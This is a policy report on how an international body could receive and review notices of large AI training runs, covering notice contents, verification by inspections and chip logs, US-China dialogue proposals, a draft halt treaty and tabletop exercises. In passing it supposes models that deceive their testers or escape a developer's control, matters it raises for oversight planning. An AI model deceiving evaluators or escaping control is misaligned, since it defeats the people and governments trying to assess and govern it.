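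According to The Indian Express, METR's assessment also mentions three unreleased models whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. A duty to report models at release would not have revealed them by the time their training ended. The three runs were so close together that separate six-month consultations would all have overlapped. A developer and a consultation body might do better to discuss a year's training programme and revisit it when the plans change.

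One alternative is to require notice when a model reaches a dangerous capability, however much computation went into it. But people with access to the same evidence may disagree about whether it has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A FLOP total is a worse measure of danger than a good capability test, but two people who calculate it honestly should get roughly the same answer.

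### What a notice could contain

A date and a FLOP total would tell other governments that a large run was coming, but not what to ask about it. Belfield's list of information that companies could share before training, which the Seoul commitments prompted, would give them more to discuss. Belfield also considers what each item could cost the company:

| Information | What others could do with it | Cost of sharing it |
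|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates, FLOP total | Prepare tests and cyber defences; estimate the model's ability | Competitors learn about release dates and costs |
| Training data | Look for material such as biological sequences | Rivals learn about valuable sources; copyright holders may sue |
| Expected capability | Judge whether the run will approach a risk threshold | Competitors learn how good the model may be |
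| Location of the cluster | Identify the responsible company and government | Attackers learn where to aim |
| Security measures | Judge whether thieves could steal the weights | Full details would expose weaknesses |
| Monitoring during training | See how the company would catch surprises | Some details could help attackers |
| Testers, their resources and time | Check later whether the company kept to its plan | Very little |

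Outsiders can compare several of these items with one another. If a company announced a 90-day run on 100,000 of the chips in the example but gave its total as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the chips would be working at only 4% of their rated speed:

3 × 10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million) ≈ 0.04

A normal figure is nearer 40%, so the company has probably made a mistake, left something out or reserved most of the cluster for other work. A consultation body could ask the company which. Belfield suggests comparing computation, training time, dataset size and the company's predicted capability in the same way.

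The paperwork should not be much of a burden, because a company has to work out nearly all of this anyway before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars. Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Belfield would publish some items and give the rest only to trusted parties such as the home government. An international body is neither the public nor the home government, and some of its members may have spies who want the weights or national companies that compete with the developer.

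Anthropic's redactions in METR's report suggest how strictly a developer might edit a notice. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish cited the risk of helping other developers go faster, as well as commercial sensitivity. The first reason should carry weight even with people who don't care about Anthropic's profits.

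A consultation body could do much of its work with the less sensitive items. Other countries can criticise a plan that gives outside testers only one week, or that includes no pause for staff to check for dangerous abilities, without knowing where the cluster is or how the training method works. They could also ask whether the dataset contains dangerous biological material without seeing the rest of it. Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to mind naming their testers in advance, because they often publish the names after training.

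According to Belfield, companies should not run into antitrust trouble if they give sensitive information to the public or to governments, but they could if they exchange it directly and privately with competitors. A body with both companies and governments as members would therefore need a secretariat that receives the notices and decides who sees which parts.

### What outsiders can check

Inspectors checking a notice would have to establish whether the announced run took place as the company described it, and whether the company carried out other large runs that it didn't announce. The second is much harder, because a company can show inspectors the records of one run more easily than it can prove that it carried out no others.

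*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that governments can use satellite images and intelligence to learn the broad outline of another state's investment in chips and electricity without the developer's help. These sources do not reliably show which computations the chips perform.

Inspectors could learn far more with the host's cooperation. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in, and they could also interview staff. Checking what the chips did is harder. A developer could log its chips' work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of it in a data centre that both sides trust. No such data centre exists yet, and most of the technical methods need years of research.

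Estimates differ on how long verification would take to develop. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about the computations in a data centre, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports much wider disagreement about building checks into the chips themselves. The most optimistic experts expect this to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

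The board, a group of independent scientists, also describes a simpler system. A developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the political obstacles. One practical obstacle is that some leading developers own their data centres, so a third party would have to confirm their notices.

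A consultation body can work with weaker verification than a treaty that bans training. Under a ban, one undetected run could defeat the treaty's purpose, and states that obeyed would fall behind. If a body only discusses planned runs, a mostly accurate notice still gives its members something useful to discuss. If the duty to notify were legally binding, submitting a false notice would also break a rule, while rejecting the body's advice would not.

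However, inspectors could not check the most important claims by counting chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that even developers cannot directly verify many properties of their own models, and that current methods for examining a model's inner workings are too weak to convince another party. A company might report its FLOP total truthfully and still be wrong about whether the model will deceive its testers.

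Evaluators with inside access can partly make up for this, but they need time. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks. Mowshowitz notes that it included about 15 staff interviews and frequent meetings with two of the company's researchers, and METR still changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times. An assessment of that length that began on the first day of a 90-day run would end with less than two weeks of training left. To give a body such evidence in time to influence a run, the evaluators would have to be inside the company before the notice arrived.

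## Proposals for an AI consultation body, tested on one hypothetical run

Researchers have proposed several ways for governments to discuss or control AI development, from exchanging testing methods to banning large training runs by treaty. They disagree about whether to start with voluntary talks.

### From an exchange of methods to a ban

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make the most modest proposal. They want American and Chinese experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models for a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The two sides would not trade concessions, and MacCarthy and Schonander advise against aiming for a treaty or even shared norms. Limits on releasing models might come up later, once the two sides trust each other more. They point to the 2024 declaration on nuclear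 weapons, which each country was willing to follow whatever the other did.

The weakness of this approach is that it rules out the kind of conditional promise developers want. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 the company asked for a way developers could slow down or stop together, which experts who only compare testing methods can't arrange.

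The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would add emergency procedures. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for reporting incidents and review them afterwards. They model it on the maritime safety talks that the United States and China agreed on in 1998. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

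Elmgren and his colleague Clarissa Koh had earlier proposed a voluntary channel without enforceable commitments, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, because they thought it was achievable. They expected Americans to worry that China would demand concessions for joining, as it had with earlier channels, and argued that the best protection against this is for both governments to feel about equally at risk. They also wanted officials to use the channel between emergencies. Nobody answered calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or a mid-air collision in 2001, and the separate defence line needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Routine exchanges could also carry notices of planned training runs, although this is not among the four tasks that Godek and Elmgren list.

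The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), proposed that the two governments discuss slowing AI development itself. They would define a "genuine security threat" serious enough to require a slowdown, set up a working group on how each side tests and restricts models, and encourage the publication of research on keeping models under control. The think tank did not expect a treaty, but argued that self-interest was enough reason to talk, because a model that escaped from an American company could cause chaos in China and threaten the Communist Party's rule.

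On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Chinese state television demanded proof, in a post, that any rules would bind American companies too. Each government seemed to be waiting for the other to show restraint first. If they were sincere, they were in a stag hunt, where each side will cooperate only if it expects the other to. They may instead have been using each other as an excuse. The summit did not define a threat that would justify slowing down.

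*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a path from voluntary to binding rules. Companies would first notify their own government of large runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, including a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually they might need regulators' approval for the run. An International AI Agency would align national rules and check that states applied them. States that failed its checks could not import large quantities of the most advanced chips. Developers could not avoid this restriction by stockpiling, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

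Belfield prefers to begin with small steps because he expects each one to create pressure for the next. A government that regulates its own developers will want other governments to do the same. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But the agency took thirteen years to agree on a standard text for inspections. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would not have a standard text until 2040. Belfield's first step has also proved easy to reverse, since President Trump in 2025 revoked the American duty to report planned runs.

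The chip incentive would work best on countries that import chips, such as the United Arab Emirates. It would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and carry out most of the largest training runs. Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is the more likely outcome.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most demanding of these proposals. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. The 90-day run in the earlier example is 300 times larger than the ban would allow. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods would make these thresholds too high.

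Its four authors think only a halt is acceptable, because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable and nobody can reliably predict which run will produce a dangerous model. Yet they accept that no government is ready to sign a halt agreement, and they sketch a path that begins with voluntary steps. In its second stage, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs. The authors present this path as hypothetical and do not recommend it, but it shows that people who think consultation is far too weak may still see it as a useful step toward a ban.

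### One run, reviewed by a body without a veto

Take the 90-day run from the start of the report, which a company in country A plans to begin on 1 March despite fears in countries B and C about biological weapons. Suppose all three countries belong to a consultation body, and developers in member countries have promised to give 60 days' notice of a run and not to start it before the notice period ends.

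| Date | Step | Who could refuse | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | The company announces the dates, the FLOP total and its plans for testing | The company, or country A on grounds of national security | B and C must rely on rumours, satellite images and intelligence; they can ask A in public whether a run is planned |
| By 15 January | B and C ask questions | The company, to protect secrets | The experts list what it would not answer |
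| By 9 February | Independent experts give an opinion | The company, by withholding test results; A, if the opinion needs every member's consent | The experts give a narrower opinion, or none |
| By 19 February | The company replies to each recommendation | The company | The body publishes the opinion with a note that there was no reply |
| 1 March | The company decides | Only A could forbid the run | The company trains the model, with or without changes |

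Country A has influence at almost every step. It can stop the company from sending a notice or require it to send one. It can also turn the experts' advice into an order, as Canada did with international advice on ocean fertilisation. B and C can do none of this, so much of their effort should go into persuading A during the ten days between the reply and the start of the run.

The schedule leaves the experts only 25 days to write their opinion, so they would have to depend on evaluators who already worked inside the company.

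Suppose the experts recommend removing biological sequence data from the training set and pausing the run twice so that outsiders can test the model. B and C ask the company to abandon the run altogether. The company agrees to the safety change but refuses to abandon the run.

### What the developer would accept

The company's answer follows from the rule c < p × L, in which c is the cost of agreeing, p the chance that others notice a refusal and L the resulting loss. The units here are invented. The safety change costs the company 10 and the halt costs it 100:

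| Situation | p | L | p × L | Safety change (costs 10) | Halt (costs 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company faces criticism alone | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | Accepts | Refuses |
| Customers, lenders or chip suppliers act on the opinion | 0.5 | 250 | 125 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Secret state project with the same outside penalties | 0.1 | 250 | 25 | Accepts | Refuses |
| Secret state project without them | 0.1 | 60 | 6 | Refuses | Refuses |

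Publicity alone can't secure the halt, because p × L would be only 60 even if everyone noticed the refusal. But it could change the company's decision on a less costly request. If postponing the run for three months cost the company 40, it would refuse at p = 0.5 and agree at p = 0.7, when the expected loss reaches 42.

The body could also try to reduce c, the company's cost of halting, much of which comes from rivals who keep training. If the company's main rivals agreed to stop too, c might fall from 100 to 25, and the company would then accept a halt without any outside penalty. Arranging this may be the most useful thing a body without a veto could do, but it works only if the company can check that its rivals have stopped.

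A secret state project is the hardest case. It has no customers to lose, so the last row of the table is more realistic than the one above it. The body might not even know about the run. States would have to find such projects through intelligence or inspections, at a cost.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies how long two countries would pay that cost to sustain a voluntary pause. In the model, the pause can last while the monitoring needed to deter secret progress costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. At first, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, partly because it has fewer of the leader's advances left to copy as it gets closer. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years catching up takes only 5.74 months. The leader then has less time to react to a secret project and must watch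 more closely.

In Gan's main example, the pause becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If both countries verifiably carry out safety research during the pause, it can last 25.5 months. These durations depend on payoffs that Gan assumed. A consultation body may be able to prolong a pause by making monitoring cheaper, for example with standard notices and inspectors whom both sides accept.

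### Features that would make refusal harder

A standstill period gives the experts time to finish. The company should give notice early enough for the 60 days to run while it is still installing chips, when waiting costs it little. Leaving the finished cluster in the earlier example idle for 60 days would cost $288 million. The rule must also define when training begins, or a company could start early and call the work preparatory, as Laos did at Xayaburi. It might allow tests of up to 10^24 FLOP in total, which the cluster in the example could complete in about seven hours. The period should end on a fixed date unless the company agrees to extend it. Otherwise a rival's government could keep asking questions to delay the run, and developers would soon stop sending notices.

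A duty to give reasons may prove useful later, even if the company replies with a page of generalities. In the whaling case, Japan's thin record of considering advice counted against it in court. A written refusal to remove biological data could similarly matter to a court, an insurer or a parliament if the model later helped someone make a weapon. The duty works best if the company must answer each recommendation separately.

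Publication raises p. It also makes it harder for a company to claim credit for half measures, the situation in which foreign criticism had its largest effect on American voters. But a company that expects its notice to become public will disclose less in it, so the body could keep the notice confidential and publish the recommendations, the replies and a list of unanswered questions. It should also publish favourable opinions and criticise sparingly. If it condemned ten runs in a row and nothing went wrong, customers would start to ignore it and L would fall.

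An expert secretariat could prevent two problems that have spoiled earlier talks. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the poor results of the 2024 Geneva meeting partly on the United States sending technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel recalls that other talks turned into airings of grievances. Permanent staff could prepare the questions and keep the meeting to them. Belfield suggests a permanent secretariat for the AI summits, partly to check between meetings whether companies keep their promises.

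The opinion must also reach someone who can act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the American nor the Chinese government has an institution that combines the ability to test models, authority over national security and access to top leaders. Even a good opinion could reach a diplomat with no influence over the ministry that wants the run. The secretariat would need a named contact in each government who could put the opinion before a minister within the ten days.

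Links to outside penalties change the company's answer the most, raising L from 60 to 250. Governments would probably have to create these links themselves, because AI has no equivalent of the banks that penalise countries with weak rules against money laundering.

A stronger penalty, however, makes the opinion more like a veto. Developers would fight over who appoints the experts, and a home government that wanted the run might leave the body, as Japan left the International Whaling Commission. A sensible compromise would penalize only conduct that is easy to prove, such as failing to give notice or starting the run early, and let customers and insurers decide how much weight to give the opinion.

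### What players did in tabletop exercises

Several groups have simulated AI crises in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies. None was designed to test a consultation body, but some included negotiations over how fast to develop AI.

The largest set of games is from Intelligence Rising, which simulates a race between American and Chinese governments and companies to build AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what its facilitators observed in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Players in charge of companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in their own decisions. Secret breaches of agreements were common. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty against research that advances AI before the necessary safety work is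 complete, then continues that research in secret. Negotiations near the end of the game usually failed.

The best results came when players recognised the danger early, spent years building trust and then agreed on treaties with strict verification. This supports starting talks before a crisis but gives little support to talks that never lead to verification. The evidence is limited because it comes from the facilitators' recollections, and they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. Players also risk nothing by cheating, whereas a real company could lose customers.

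*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet ministers while criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. In the scenario, their government had funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. They could not independently assess the model and depended on what the company chose to tell them. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. The officials thought public funding and government contracts could give them leverage to obtain more information. A consultation body's members could use the same leverage to demand full notices from companies they pay.

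*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an American exercise in which participants faced a $200 billion Chinese programme to build human-level AI within a year. Given the same scenario, participants who worried most about falling behind recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. An expert opinion that describes only the dangers of a run may therefore fail to persuade a government that believes the winner will gain a lasting advantage. The experts would also need to examine whether that belief is right.

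### Cover, secrets and delay

A developer could use consultation as cover by sending a notice, changing something minor and then presenting the run as internationally reviewed, much as Laos defended the Xayaburi dam. In Intelligence Rising, some players praised safety in public and neglected it in private, which suggests that developers might do the same. The body can limit the damage by never certifying a run as safe and always publishing the recommendations the developer rejected. Some risk will remain, because many people will hear that the developer consulted and never read the opinion.

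The objection about secrets is less serious for a body of American allies, which could handle more detail than one that includes China. But a body of allies would lose the chance to reassure China, whose government is the most likely to fear an American run. Either body could copy some protection from existing organisations. The draft treaty quotes a rule that forbids an agency's staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work, though this would not stop a member state from passing a notice to its own developers. Members should therefore see only what they need to ask useful questions.

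Fear of leaks can also block stronger measures. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. A few years of consultation without a leak might make AI developers less hostile to inspections, though one serious leak could make them more hostile.

The deepest disagreement is over whether non-binding steps lead to binding rules or replace them. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that states facing a new technology start with narrow, practical measures and build on them, as they did in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, and almost never begin with a comprehensive regime. These examples are all successes, so they can't show how often small steps failed to develop into anything broader.

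Opponents reply that AI leaves too little time for this. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes export controls and pre-release testing as far too weak, and calls for an immediate international prohibition. The draft treaty gives more specific reasons against waiting. Once a developer has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments must control how people use it as well as what others train, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Chips also spread to more places each year, and states may build secret data centres.

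The record in other fields is mixed. American and Soviet missile notifications broadened over time, but the binding rules on ocean fertilisation have still not entered into force. The Mekong commission went from considering a ten-year pause on dam building to advising on how to build each dam. A government under pressure to regulate AI could similarly point to a consultation body as proof that it was already acting.

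How a body spends its first years probably matters more than whether it starts without a veto. It will have built much of what a treaty needs if it agrees on a standard notice, trains inspectors and tests ways of checking what chips compute, but meetings alone will leave governments no better prepared. Members could also decide at the outset what would oblige them to open negotiations on binding limits, such as a developer rejecting an expert warning and then having the accident it predicted. That trigger works only after the harm, so a review on a fixed date, perhaps two years after the first notice, would be safer.
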